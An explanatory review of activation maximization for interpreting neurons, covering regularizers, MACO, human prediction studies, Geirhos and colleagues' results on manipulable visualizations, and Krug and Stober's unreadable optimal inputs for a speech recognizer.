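# Limits of Activation Maximization for Explaining Neurons in Audio and Text Models

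## What activation maximization does and what it assumes

Activation maximization is a technique for studying artificial neural networks. A researcher picks one neuron in a trained network and computes an input that makes that neuron respond as strongly as possible. This input serves as an explanation of what the neuron detects. If it is an image full of feathers, the neuron presumably detects feathers. Researchers usually call the technique feature visualization when they apply it to image classifiers, where the result is a picture. It is a standard tool for image models, but it works less well on sound and text, partly because of weaknesses it already has with images.

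*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces activation maximization to neuroscience experiments in the 1950s, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat various images while recording from cells in its visual cortex. One cell responded strongly to edges at a particular orientation. Hubel and Wiesel had to try images one after another, but anyone with access to an artificial network's weights can calculate how to change an image to increase a neuron's response.

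### Neurons, channels and spectrograms

A neuron is one unit of a network, and its output, the activation, is a single number. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives a worked example. A neuron receives the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 from the layer before it, and its weights, set during training, are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. It multiplies each value by its weight and adds the products, which gives 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. The ReLU function then turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the activation is 0.666. A neighbouring neuron receives the same values, but its weights are −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, so its sum is about −3.02 and it outputs zero.

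Many image networks are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position of the image. This produces a map of activations, called a channel. Feucht and Bau point out that some researchers call the entire channel a neuron, while others use the word for a single position in it.

Convolutional networks can also process sound if the recording is first converted into a spectrogram, a picture with time on one axis, frequency on the other, and intensity as the value at each point. The speech recogniser in *Gradient-Adjusted Neuron Activation Profiles for Comprehensive Introspection of Convolutional Speech Recognition Models* (2020) has 11 convolutional layers and predicts letters from spectrograms. Other speech networks predict phonemes, the smallest units of sound that distinguish one word from another, such as the "b" in "bat" and the "p" in "pat". A researcher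 can look for the spectrogram that most excites the neuron for "p", just as they can look for the picture that most excites the neuron for "pineapple".

### The objective and the loop

Written as a formula, the method looks for

x* = the x that maximizes a(x) − λR(x).

Here x is the input and a(x) is the neuron's activation. R(x) is a regularizer, a penalty that grows as the input becomes less realistic, for instance when neighbouring pixels differ sharply. λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the activation, as in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025). When λ is zero, only the activation matters, and the result on image networks is usually noise that no one can interpret. This is why so much of the image research has gone into regularizers.

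The computation is a loop:

1. Choose a neuron and hold all the network's weights fixed.
2. Fill the input with random noise.
3. Run the network on the input and read off the activation.
4. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to the input. For every pixel this gives the rate at which the objective would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter.
5. Change the input by a small step in the direction of the gradient.
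6. Repeat from step 3 until the activation stops rising or a preset number of steps has passed.

Each update is x_new = x + ε(∂a/∂x − λ ∂R/∂x), where ε is the step size. *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data* (2022) explains that this procedure is almost the same as training a network, except that the input changes and the weights stay fixed.

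The loop is not specific to photographs. *Convolutional Recurrent Neural Networks for Polyphonic Sound Event Detection* (2017) applies it to networks that detect everyday sounds, starting from Gaussian noise and stopping after 100 updates. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), Zhu and Cangelosi run the loop for 1,000 updates on three convolutional image networks and a vision transformer, which handles an image as a sequence of patches. The loop does need an input that can change by tiny amounts, as pixels and spectrogram values can but words cannot.

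Activation maximization is also not guaranteed to find the best possible input. It stops at a local maximum, where no small change improves the result, and a different random start may lead to a different maximum. The result is usually called the "optimal input", even if a better one exists.

The researcher also has to choose whether to maximize the activation at one position, the activation of a whole channel, or the score for an output class. A classifier normally converts its raw class scores into probabilities that add up to one. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) observe in *Feature Visualization* that the easiest way to raise one class's probability is often to lower the others, and they got better images by maximizing the raw score. But maximizing one class's raw score can also raise the scores of similar classes. Nguyen and colleagues note that maximizing the neuron for "hartebeest"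 is likely to excite the neuron for "impala" as well, because the two antelopes look alike. The resulting image may then leave out the features that distinguish a hartebeest from an impala.

### A case where the method is exact

Take a neuron that only multiplies and adds, so that a(x) = w·x, where w is its list of weights. Without some limit on x the activation could grow forever, so let x have length 1. The activation then equals the length of w times the cosine of the angle between x and w. The cosine is largest when the two point the same way, and the optimum is

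x* = w / ‖w‖,

the weights divided by their length. With two inputs and the weights (3, 4), the length is 5, the optimum is (0.6, 0.8) and the activation there is 5. For any other input of length 1, the activation is 5 times the cosine of its angle to (0.6, 0.8). Anyone who has the optimum and its activation can therefore work out the neuron's response to every possible input. The picture shows exactly what the neuron computes.

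If the penalty R(x) is the squared length of x, the optimum is w/(2λ), which differs from the answer above only in brightness.

Even in this simple case, the result depends on the kind of limit. Pixels normally have a minimum and a maximum value, say 0 and 1. Under that limit, the best input is (1, 1) for both the weights (3, 4) and the weights (1, 100), so it shows which weights are positive but not their relative size. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that, for linear neurons with more than one input, confining the inputs to a box removes the guarantee, though regularization can restore it.

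### Why the guarantee disappears in a deep network

For the linear neuron, the gradient is w at every point, so the loop moves the input in the same direction wherever it starts. In a deep network, operations such as ReLU between the input and the neuron switch parts of the computation on and off depending on the input, so the gradient at one input describes the network's behaviour only near that input.

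A toy example shows what an optimal input can leave out. Let u be a pattern of length 1, and suppose that a neuron computes ReLU(u·x) + 0.9 × ReLU(−u·x). It responds with 1 to u and with 0.9 to −u, and its optimal input is u. A simpler neuron that computes just ReLU(u·x) has the same optimal input and the same activation there. The optimal inputs therefore can't distinguish the two neurons, even though the simpler one does not respond to −u at all.

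Geirhos and colleagues formalize this observation as a theorem. They suppose that an observer knows where a function reaches its highest and lowest values, and what those values are, and must predict its value at a new input. Guessing halfway between the two values is never wrong by more than half the range. For neural networks, no prediction rule can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule and any starting function, there is another function with the same highest and lowest points and values on which the rule does no better than the halfway guess. The observer cannot even be sure whether the new value is closer to the highest or the lowest. The same holds for functions that only increase or only decrease.

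This worst-case result proves that misleading cases exist among possible networks, but it doesn't establish how common they are in networks that people train. Geirhos and colleagues say that the argument extends to explanations built from the real inputs with the highest activations. The result means that the optimum is not sufficient evidence on its own.

### What the first experiments found

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced and named activation maximization in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They rescaled the input after every step to the average length of the training examples, instead of using a separate penalty R(x). Their networks were small by later standards and were trained on either 28 × 28 pixel handwritten digits or 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural images.

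To test how much the random start mattered, they ran the loop from nine different starts for each neuron. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern and similar activations. This surprised them, because a neuron in the third layer is a highly irregular function of its input and could easily have had many separate peaks. They wrote that either they had been "consistently lucky" or these neurons tended to have a single dominant peak. They also fed each optimal pattern to the other neurons and found that the patterns were mostly specific to their own neurons.

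They reported a limit to this agreement. On natural patches of 20 × 20 pixels, the optimization no longer converged to a single optimum. They suspected the method had worked on the earlier data because those data were simple. They doubted that neurons in higher layers would still have a simple representation as images grew, but hoped convolutional networks might help.

Ten years later Nguyen and colleagues reported that different random starts on larger networks often do end in similar images. They also note that one neuron in an image classifier responds to both human faces and lion faces, so a neuron can have more than one kind of trigger even when repeated runs produce the same kind of picture. Agreement between starts suggests that the optimizer is stable, but it can't establish that the neuron responds to nothing else.

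### The case for computing inputs instead of collecting them

A simpler way to find out what excites a neuron is to run the network on a large collection of real inputs and look at those that activate it, often the ones that activate it most. These inputs are called dataset examples. Erhan and colleagues considered this approach first and saw two difficulties: deciding how many examples to keep, and working out which part of each one matters. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the second with a photograph of a bird on a branch, where either the bird or the branch might be exciting the neuron. The collection may also lack the images needed to tell which.

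Optimization is meant to separate what causes a neuron's response from what merely accompanies it. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert compare dataset examples with optimized images for several neurons. The dataset examples leave open whether one neuron detects baseballs or stripes, whether another detects animal faces or only snouts, and whether a third detects clouds or fluffiness in general. The optimized image starts as noise, so baseballs and clouds should appear in it only if they raise the activation. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) call this a causal link, because everything in the image is there to make the neuron respond more.

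The argument soundly identifies a cause of the neuron's response to the optimized image, but extending that conclusion to photographs or recordings needs further support. For that support, Olah and colleagues use dataset examples to check how the neuron behaves in practice and whether it reacts to a second kind of input.

### Three assumptions

An optimal input explains a neuron only if three things are true:

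1. The optimum resembles inputs that the network meets in use.
2. A person can recognise what the optimum shows.
3. One input can stand for everything that the neuron responds to.

The loop does not by itself make the optimized input resemble real ones. Erhan and colleagues let pixel values go outside the range of the training data, and when they tried to keep the digits within range, the results got worse. Regularizers pull the optimum towards realistic inputs, but *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that a hand-designed penalty may introduce its own bias.

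The 2009 report already assumes that people can display the inputs and find them meaningful, and it tests the method only on images. Human judgement can also affect which result is chosen. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies the method to a model of brain responses and computes five images for a region known to respond to faces. The image that looked most like a face did not have the highest activation, and the paper recommends choosing by inspection. Anyone can do that with faces, but it is much harder to know which result to prefer when the results are unfamiliar spectrograms.

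Activation maximization assumes that one input can represent everything a neuron responds to. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert concede that optimization generally yields "just one extremely positive example", while a dataset also contains inputs that excite the neuron moderately or slightly. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, pose the most serious difficulty for this assumption. Olah and colleagues describe one in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

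## How optimized images are made readable, and how far they explain neurons

Without a regularizer, the loop usually produces noise that looks like fine speckle. Speckle is high-frequency, meaning that its brightness changes abruptly between neighbouring pixels, whereas most of a photograph's content is low-frequency because its brightness mostly changes slowly. Zhu and Cangelosi trace the problem to the gradient, which often has large components in high-frequency directions. Each step adds a little more fine pattern until it dominates the image.

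The same sensitivity makes adversarial examples possible. These are images altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to change a network's answer. Zhu and Cangelosi make them with almost the same loop, but they start from a photograph of a ladybug instead of noise and raise the score for "monarch butterfly". On a scale from 0 to 1, they let each pixel change by at most 0.01 for the convolutional network ResNet50V2 and 0.05 for a vision transformer. After 30 steps, the networks classify the picture as a monarch butterfly, though it still looks like a ladybug. So an input can raise a neuron's activation a great deal without showing anything a person would connect with that neuron.

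The noise may therefore be the correct answer to the question of what excites the neuron most. An essay titled *Feature Visualization* (not the 2017 article of the same name by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert) points out that nobody has conclusively shown that classifiers ignore such patterns in real photographs. Researchers who suppress the noise are instead asking which input excites the neuron most among those that look somewhat like photographs. Their methods differ in how they define resemblance to a photograph.

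### Penalties and random shifts

One early repair penalizes total variation, the sum of the brightness differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(x) = Σ |x(i+1, j) − x(i, j)| + |x(i, j+1) − x(i, j)|.

The total variation penalty takes the place of R(x) in the objective. A row of four pixels with the values 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 has a total variation of 1.8. A smooth ramp, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, and a single sharp edge, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, each have a total variation of 0.6. The penalty is therefore largest when brightness repeatedly rises and falls. It encodes the knowledge that neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar.

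Fur, grass and the outline of an object all contain real high-frequency detail. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, review earlier fixes and note that penalizing high frequencies also removes real detail, including edges. Blurring the image after every step has the same effect. A bilateral filter, which smooths the inside of a region but not its border, removes less of this detail.

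Another way to make the image readable is to randomly shift it by a few pixels, rotate it by a few degrees or rescale it before each measurement of the activation. The optimization then maximizes the average activation over these random changes, E[a(τ(x))], where τ is one such change.

Averaging a neuron's activation over small shifts of the input works against fine patterns. Suppose a neuron has four inputs with weights (1, −1, 1, −1). The input (1, 0, 1, 0) gives an activation of 2, but shifting it one pixel in either direction, wrapping around at the ends, produces (0, 1, 0, 1) and an activation of −2. The average over the original and the two shifted positions is about −0.67. With the coarser weights (1, 1, −1, −1), the input (1, 1, 0, 0) also gives 2, but a shift in either direction gives 0, so the average is about 0.67.

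Random shifts require no photographs. They build in the assumption that an object stays the same when the camera moves a little. Fel and colleagues report that deeper networks need more and stronger transformations of this kind, and that on the most recent networks they tried, no number of them was enough.

### Optimizing waves instead of pixels

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of striped wave patterns, from very broad bands to stripes a pixel or two wide. Every wave has a magnitude, which says how strong the stripes are, and a phase, which says where the light and dark bands fall. In 2017 Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had the loop change these wave coefficients instead of the pixels:

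x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z).

z is the list of numbers that the loop adjusts, w is a fixed list of weights, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and F⁻¹ turns the result into an image. The weights are larger for low frequencies because these are stronger in photographs.

Suppose a broad wave has weight 10, a fine wave has weight 1, and the activation is equally sensitive to both. A change in z is multiplied by the wave's weight when it reaches the image, so the gradient with respect to z is ten times larger for the broad wave. Plain gradient ascent therefore takes a step in z that is ten times larger, and the weight multiplies that step by ten again in the image. As a result, the broad wave grows 100 times as fast as the fine one.

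The set of possible images is the same as before, but the optimization reaches smooth ones much sooner. Mathematicians call this preconditioning. According to Fel and colleagues, an advantage over blurring is that fine detail can still appear if the gradient consistently pushes the image toward it. The method adds knowledge of roughly how much of each frequency a photograph contains.

### Generator networks

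A generator is a second network, trained on photographs, that turns a short list of numbers (a code) into a realistic picture. Anh Nguyen and co-workers used generators for activation maximization in 2016. Their method keeps both networks fixed and adjusts only the code c, from which the generator produces the image x = G(c). The gradient passes from the neuron back to the image, then through the generator to the code.

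A generator supplies far more knowledge than the other methods of making images readable, because it has learned textures, lighting, the shapes of objects and which things tend to occur together. The pictures are often very realistic, but Fel and colleagues object that nobody can separate the generator's contribution from that of the network under study. If the result is a dog on grass, the neuron may respond to grass, or the generator may have added grass because its training photographs of dogs usually included some. Optimization was supposed to remove this ambiguity, which also arose in the example of the bird on the branch.

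### MACO: fixed magnitudes, free phases

Fel and colleagues wanted to make readable images for large modern networks without a generator. They first tested the weighted Fourier method on a vision transformer. They made ten images for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and averaged the images' frequency content. The optimized images had much more energy at high frequencies than ImageNet photographs do. Older networks such as VGG had not shown this problem.

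Their method is called MACO, short for magnitude constrained optimization. It writes the coefficients as

z = r e^{iφ},

where r is the list of magnitudes and φ the list of phases. The magnitudes are averages over ImageNet photographs and never change. The loop adjusts only the phases, which halves the number of values to optimize and does away with the penalty weight λ. Fel and colleagues chose to free the phases because psychophysical experiments had shown that people recognise objects mainly by phase. In effect, the photographs decide how much of each wave the image contains, and the neuron decides where the waves go.

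MACO still needs random crops, which cover about a quarter of the image on average, and weak noise. It also averages the pixel gradients over the whole run to produce a transparency mask, which fades out the parts of the image that had little effect on the neuron.

The resulting images are closer to photographs by several measures. Fel and colleagues fed 500 optimized class images to six other classifiers and counted how often each named the intended class. Across three source networks, the other classifiers got 48% to 97% of the MACO images right, compared with 20% to 64% for the weighted Fourier method. MACO images were also measured as closer to real images of the same class, with a distance of 1,097 on one vision transformer, compared with 1,817 for the weighted Fourier method.

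Fel and colleagues also found that the more readable images excited the neuron less than half as much as the less readable ones. On the vision transformer FlexiViT, their full method reached a class score of 5.12. When they removed the mask, the crops and the noise one after another, the score rose to 11.7, while the distance between the optimized images and real ones grew from 211 to 324.5. The weighted Fourier method's score rose from 3.22 to 12.4 without its transformations. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that realism is not the same as explanation, and that an image may have to depart from the statistics of photographs to reveal a spurious feature.

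The essay *Feature Visualization* raises the related problem that researchers tried many variations of these methods and kept those whose pictures made more sense to them. It compares this to a psychologist trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. Such work is useful for exploration, but a legible picture can't then confirm that the neuron detects something people can understand, because the researchers chose methods that make pictures legible. Confirmation requires a test whose outcome doesn't depend on how good the pictures look.

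### Can people predict a neuron's response?

One such test measures whether the pictures help people predict what a neuron will do. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran it on channels of the 2015 network InceptionV1, using images made with the weighted Fourier method. In the main set-up, participants saw nine optimized images that excited a channel strongly and nine that excited it as little as possible. They then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's range, and chose the one they thought excited it. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In a comparison condition, the reference images were real photographs.

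In the first experiment, ten people were right 82% of the time with optimized images and 92% with photographs. Without reference images, they did little better than guessing. On correct trials, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs, and more confident. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was larger, at 72% against 91%. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, the figures fell to 64% and 73%.

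Borowski and colleagues also tested two possible reasons why the optimized images did worse than photographs. The first was that viewers need training, but people familiar with convolutional networks did no better than lay people. The second was that randomly chosen channels are harder to interpret than those that appear in publications. Accuracy was slightly higher on hand-picked channels, but the difference was not statistically significant, and viewers were still more accurate with photographs.

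One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage when the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues answer that this is the right test because people mostly want to know how a network handles natural inputs. This is a fair answer for that purpose, but it doesn't settle whether optimized images are more informative about unusual inputs. The experiment was also easy, because the two test photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's activation. It shows that optimized images carry useful information, but not that they would help with photographs that activate a channel to a similar degree.

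The usual argument for optimization is that it separates causes from things that merely accompany them. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this more directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly excited an InceptionV1 channel and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the channel more. Someone who knows that a channel responds to a dog's eye, and not to the whole face, should be able to tell which square reduces the activation more.

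The study recruited 323 crowdworkers, and its main comparison used five groups of 50. Each group saw a different kind of reference image:

| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Optimized images | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of photographs and optimized images, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% to 67% |

Only the group without reference images differed significantly from the others. Two of the researchers did the task themselves and scored 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowdworkers, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. Simple rules that ignored the channel did almost as well. Choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden scored 63%, as did choosing the copy whose square covered an area of lower contrast.

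Zimmermann and colleagues therefore found no evidence that optimized images convey causes better than photographs do. The test could have missed a small advantage, because a square of fixed size may cover only part of the feature that matters, and accuracy tended to rise when the two copies differed more in activation. Photographs also lost the lead they had held in the earlier experiment, so neither kind of image helped much with this harder question.

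Fel and colleagues repeated the covered-square task in September 2023 with 174 participants and three networks: VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. People who saw MACO images did significantly better than those who saw images from the weighted Fourier method. The Fourier images gave no significant advantage over seeing no images. This is good evidence that the choice of prior affects how much people learn. But the study covered only output neurons and had no group that saw photographs, so it doesn't show whether MACO closes the gap that Borowski and colleagues found.

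### Changing the picture but not the behaviour

The human studies do not show whether the viewers or the pictures are at fault. Geirhos and colleagues (2023; ICML 2024) examined the pictures. They call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a neuron's picture without changing how the neuron behaves on relevant test data, and they built networks in which this happens.

Their first construction is a "fooling circuit" of six neurons, labelled A to F. F responds to feathers and D to donuts. E is a small classifier that outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for an optimized one. The other three compute

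B = max(0, D − kE)
C = max(0, F + kE − k)
A = B + C,

where k is a number larger than any activation of D or F. Let k be 100, and suppose that D is 3 and F is 8. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is max(0, −97) = 0 and C is max(0, 8) = 8. A therefore outputs 8, the same as the feather neuron. For an optimized image, E is 0, so B is 3 and C is max(0, −92) = 0. A now outputs 3, the same as the donut neuron. Anyone who runs activation maximization on A gets a donut, even though A responds to feathers in every photograph that E classifies correctly.

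The circuit depends on its classifier, E, recognising optimized images at every stage of optimization, including the initial noise. Geirhos and colleagues trained E on about 1.28 million photographs and 472,500 images from different points in optimization runs, and it classified 99.49% of new images correctly. They then made the optimized image for every neuron in the last layer of InceptionV1 show that of a different neuron. The network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

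Geirhos and colleagues' second construction needs no classifier. Optimized images usually activate a neuron far more than any photograph does, so the researchers added a term that is zero for photographs and takes effect only at those unusually high activations. Optimizing an image for any of the 512 neurons in one layer of a ResNet-50 then produced nearly the same picture, while the network's accuracy did not change.

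These are proofs of concept, and they require someone to tamper with the network. They matter most directly for audits, because a regulator who relies on optimized images to inspect a company's model could be looking at pictures the company chose. An auditor who knew about a particular trick could probably detect it, but Geirhos and colleagues expect new tricks to follow, as they have with adversarial attacks. Real examples can be manipulated too. Geirhos and colleagues cite work by Nanfack and co-workers (2024) that changes which photographs excite a neuron most while leaving its optimized images alone.

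### Different paths through an ordinary network

Most networks contain no fooling circuit, so Geirhos and colleagues also looked for a similar separation in an unmodified InceptionV1. They reasoned that if an optimized image of a cat explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons in the intermediate layers as photographs of cats do.

They chose ten classes at random and made ten optimized images for each class's output neuron. For each layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations that two images produced, which is high when the same neurons are relatively active for both. They rescaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

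The optimized images' similarity scores stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Where scores were close to 0, an optimized image of a cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza was. Geirhos and colleagues accept that an optimized image may differ from photographs in low-level features such as colour and texture, but the difference extended into layers that earlier research had associated with parts of objects.

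To test whether any unfamiliar image could produce this result, the researchers repeated the comparison with two other sets of photographs, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. Photographs of the same class in these sets were still much more similar to each other than optimized images were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset therefore can't account for the gap.

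Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". Their measurement is serious evidence for this, but the conclusion is broader than the evidence. The measurement covers only the output neurons of one network and one visualization method. It compares activations position by position, so the layout of a picture affects the score, although photographs of the same class also vary in layout. It also measures how similar the activations are, not which of them cause the final response. It does show that a synthetic image can strongly activate an output neuron without being processed like a natural image in earlier layers, a problem photographs avoid because they are natural images.

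### What the highest and lowest points can reveal

A better optimizer would not solve the problem, because the theorem from the previous section already assumes a perfect one. The theorem also assumes that every input value and the activation lie between 0 and 1, and that error is measured at the worst possible input.

The proof needs only two functions of one number, x. Both reach their lowest value, 0, at x = 0.2 and their highest value, 1, at x = 0.8. The first stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climbs steadily to 1. The second starts climbing at x = 0.2, reaches 1 at x = 0.5 and stays there. An observer who knows only the two points and their values can't tell which function they came from. At x = 0.5 one function is 0 and the other is 1, so any prediction of the value there is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Knowing that the function is a neural network doesn't help, since a large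 enough network with ReLU neurons can compute either one exactly.

Geirhos and colleagues then worked out which extra assumptions would help:

- If the function is convex, meaning that it never bulges above the straight line between two of its points, the guaranteed worst-case error falls from at least a half to at least a quarter of the range.
- If the observer knows a limit on how fast the activation can change, this helps only when the limit is low. When it is at least twice the average slope between the lowest and highest points, the error can still be half the range.
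- If the function is a straight line in one input, or a constant, the observer can predict it exactly.

Because these are worst-case results, they don't conflict with the 82% accuracy that Borowski and colleagues measured. The way people interpret optimized images may happen to suit many of the neurons in trained networks. Geirhos and colleagues say there is currently no way to know in advance whether a particular neuron is one of them. The theorem also counts a prediction as a failure if it is wrong for any single input in the allowed range, even one that no camera would produce.

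### Better priors or more constrained networks

Defenders of the method can argue that its critics tested an old version. Both human studies by the Tübingen group used the 2017 Fourier method on InceptionV1, and so did the comparison of paths. Fel and colleagues suggest that the optimized images did badly because they looked unrealistic and because people saw them in isolation. They present MACO as a first step towards more realistic images, and recommend using it alongside other methods. Their human study partly supports them, since a better prior helped people on deeper networks.

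But a prior changes only which input the optimization loop returns. It doesn't limit how the neuron responds to other inputs, and the problem in the theorem came from the lack of such a limit. A more realistic image could well activate more of the neurons that a photograph activates. Geirhos and colleagues propose their path comparison as a standard test for new methods, but Fel and colleagues didn't run it on MACO.

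The other option is to constrain the network. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples produce less high-frequency noise and tend to change their outputs more gradually, which is the kind of property that helps under the theorem. But such training is not enough by itself. Geirhos and colleagues applied the second of their two tricks to a robust ResNet-50 and again made the pictures in one layer nearly identical, while accuracy fell only from 63.92% to 63.78%.

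Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether neurons that behave more like the exact linear case are easier to understand. For 84 neurons in InceptionV1, they started the loop from strongly exciting photographs and measured how sharply the gradient turned from one step to the next. Neurons whose gradients turned less in the first steps tended to be easier for people to interpret in an earlier experiment (rank correlation −0.36). A second measure, how far the whole path strayed from a straight line, showed almost no correlation with interpretability (0.02). They call these results preliminary and have not trained a network to be more linear to see whether its pictures improve.

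In a summary of the work for ICML, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues recommend the method for exploration and generating hypotheses, but not for confirming them. The essay on legibility reaches roughly the same conclusion through different reasoning.

### Recent work on images

By 2025, researchers were applying the method to larger networks and to more of their layers. Zhu and Cangelosi's study covers both output neurons and intermediate channels. In the convolutional network MobileNet, they report edges and fine textures in early layers, honeycombs and spirals in the middle, and patterns resembling fur, eyes or flowers near the end. The vision transformer represents each image patch as a list of numbers, and they treat one position in that list as a channel, combining its values over all patches. The transformer's images were more abstract and had less clear outlines. They found that results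 were generally harder to interpret for larger models, which agrees with the lower accuracy Fel and colleagues measured for a vision transformer in 2023.

Earlier work had already studied intermediate layers. Borowski and colleagues tested channels in these layers, and Fel and colleagues showed images for channels inside FlexiViT.

Zhu and Cangelosi credit the Fourier transform with suppressing high-frequency noise, but their published update rule has no weights that favour low frequencies. Without such weights, plain gradient ascent on Fourier coefficients changes the image in the same direction as gradient ascent on pixels. If their images are cleaner, the more likely reason is the random shifting, scaling and rotation they also apply, or some detail of the optimizer that the equations leave out.

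Zhu and Cangelosi don't answer the earlier criticisms. They judge the optimized images by looking at them. They don't compare them with photographs, check whether both follow the same path through the network, or test whether people can predict a neuron's response. They list human interpretability as an open problem.

The two 2026 papers mentioned in the previous section also leave open how far optimized images explain neurons. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* warns about hand-designed penalties, a warning that applies to several of the repairs above. The TRIBE v2 paper recommends choosing by inspection, but when nobody knows what the neuron prefers, that means choosing the picture that looks most familiar.

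## What happened when the method was applied to speech spectrograms

With photographs, a researcher can look at an optimized input and judge whether it resembles anything. Krug and Stober (2018) found this much harder with speech. In *Introspection for convolutional automatic speech recognition*, they computed optimal inputs for a network that turns spectrograms into letters. They could describe the results for the first two layers, but the optimal input for the letter "a" did not look like a spectrogram.

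### The recogniser and the optimization

Krug and Stober based their network on Wav2Letter, a speech recogniser made entirely of convolutional layers. They wanted a network that works much like an image classifier so that computer vision techniques would carry over. They trained it on LibriSpeech, which contains about 1,000 hours of audiobook readings. The spectrograms have 128 mel-frequency bins, which divide low frequencies more finely than high ones because speech is concentrated there.

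The network can use 206 time steps for each letter it predicts. Krug and Stober took most of the design and training procedure from *Transfer Learning for Speech Recognition on a Budget* (Kunze, Kirsch and colleagues, 2017), which used spectrograms with steps 8 milliseconds apart. At that rate, 206 steps last about 1.65 seconds, long enough for several words. Kunze and colleagues' English model got 13.66% of letters wrong on a standard test, with some help from a language model. If the 2018 version performed similarly, it had learned a lot about speech, so poor training can't explain the unreadable results.

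The optimization started from a random input of 206 × 128 values and ran for 250 steps. It used Adam, a form of gradient ascent that adapts the step size for each value, with a learning rate of 0.05. Two penalties, called L1 and L2, each had a weight of 0.001. In their usual form, the objective is

a(x) − 0.001 Σ|xᵢ| − 0.001 Σxᵢ².

Both penalties pull every value towards zero. Kunze and colleagues' procedure rescales each recording to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so an input of all zeros represents average intensity everywhere, not silence.

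To choose neurons, Krug and Stober picked a random stretch of speech that the network had labelled "a" and took the neuron in each layer that responded most strongly to it. At the output, this was the neuron for "a". In most other layers, they chose the channel with the highest average activation over time. This ensured that each neuron responded to some pattern in real speech, though a strong response to one "a" doesn't mean that a neuron is specific to that letter.

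### Readable near the input, unreadable near the output

The paper shows four optimal inputs. The one for a neuron in layer 1 contains a shift of intensity towards higher frequencies. The one for a neuron in layer 2 combines several changes in intensity, mostly at low frequencies. In the other two, for layer 8 and the output, Krug and Stober found no pattern they could interpret.

The optimal input for "a" also had areas of zeros at its beginning and end. Krug and Stober inferred that the network does not use its whole 1.65 seconds and could be made smaller. The L1 penalty complicates this inference, because it drives a value to zero whenever the value would raise the activation by less than it would raise the penalty. The zeros show that those moments had little influence near this one optimum, but the same moments may matter for other inputs. Krug and Stober found better support in *Gradient-Adjusted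 Neuron Activation Profiles for Comprehensive Introspection of Convolutional Speech Recognition Models* (2020). They averaged a similar network's responses to real recordings, weighted by how much each response affected the prediction. These averages also fell to zero away from the predicted sound.

### Two explanations

Krug and Stober's first explanation is that neurons in higher layers respond to so many different patterns that a single optimal input no longer looks natural. This is plausible for the letter "a", which sounds different in "cat", "father" and "make". Researchers call a neuron multifaceted if it responds to several forms of one concept.

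When a neuron responds to several patterns, its optimal input can be natural or unnatural, depending on how the neuron combines them. Let u and v be perpendicular patterns of length 1 that represent two pronunciations, and consider only inputs x of length 1. If the neuron outputs the larger of u·x and v·x, its optimal input is either u or v, a clean example of one pronunciation. If it outputs ReLU(u·x) + ReLU(v·x), it outputs 1 for either pronunciation alone and about 1.41 for an equal mixture of the two, so its optimal input is a blend that no speaker would produce.

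Krug and Stober's explanation works only if the neurons add patterns together in this way, and they didn't test whether theirs do. They could have checked this with little extra computation by repeating the loop from different random starts, as Erhan and colleagues did in 2009. For a neuron that takes the larger value instead of adding, the loop should sometimes produce u and sometimes v. The paper reports only one result per neuron.

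A related reason, given in the 2020 paper, is that the objective doesn't constrain when a pattern occurs, so the loop can put the same pattern in several places. For second-layer neurons that respond to the sound "t", the optimal input contained several quick drops in intensity, although a single "t" has only one. Optimal inputs for deeper layers were also repetitive. Krug and Stober could tell these inputs apart but left them out because they looked too unnatural to interpret easily.

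Their second explanation is that people can more easily recognize a distorted version of something real in a photograph than in a spectrogram. A distorted dog's eye still looks like an eye, but few people know what even an undistorted "a" looks like in a spectrogram.

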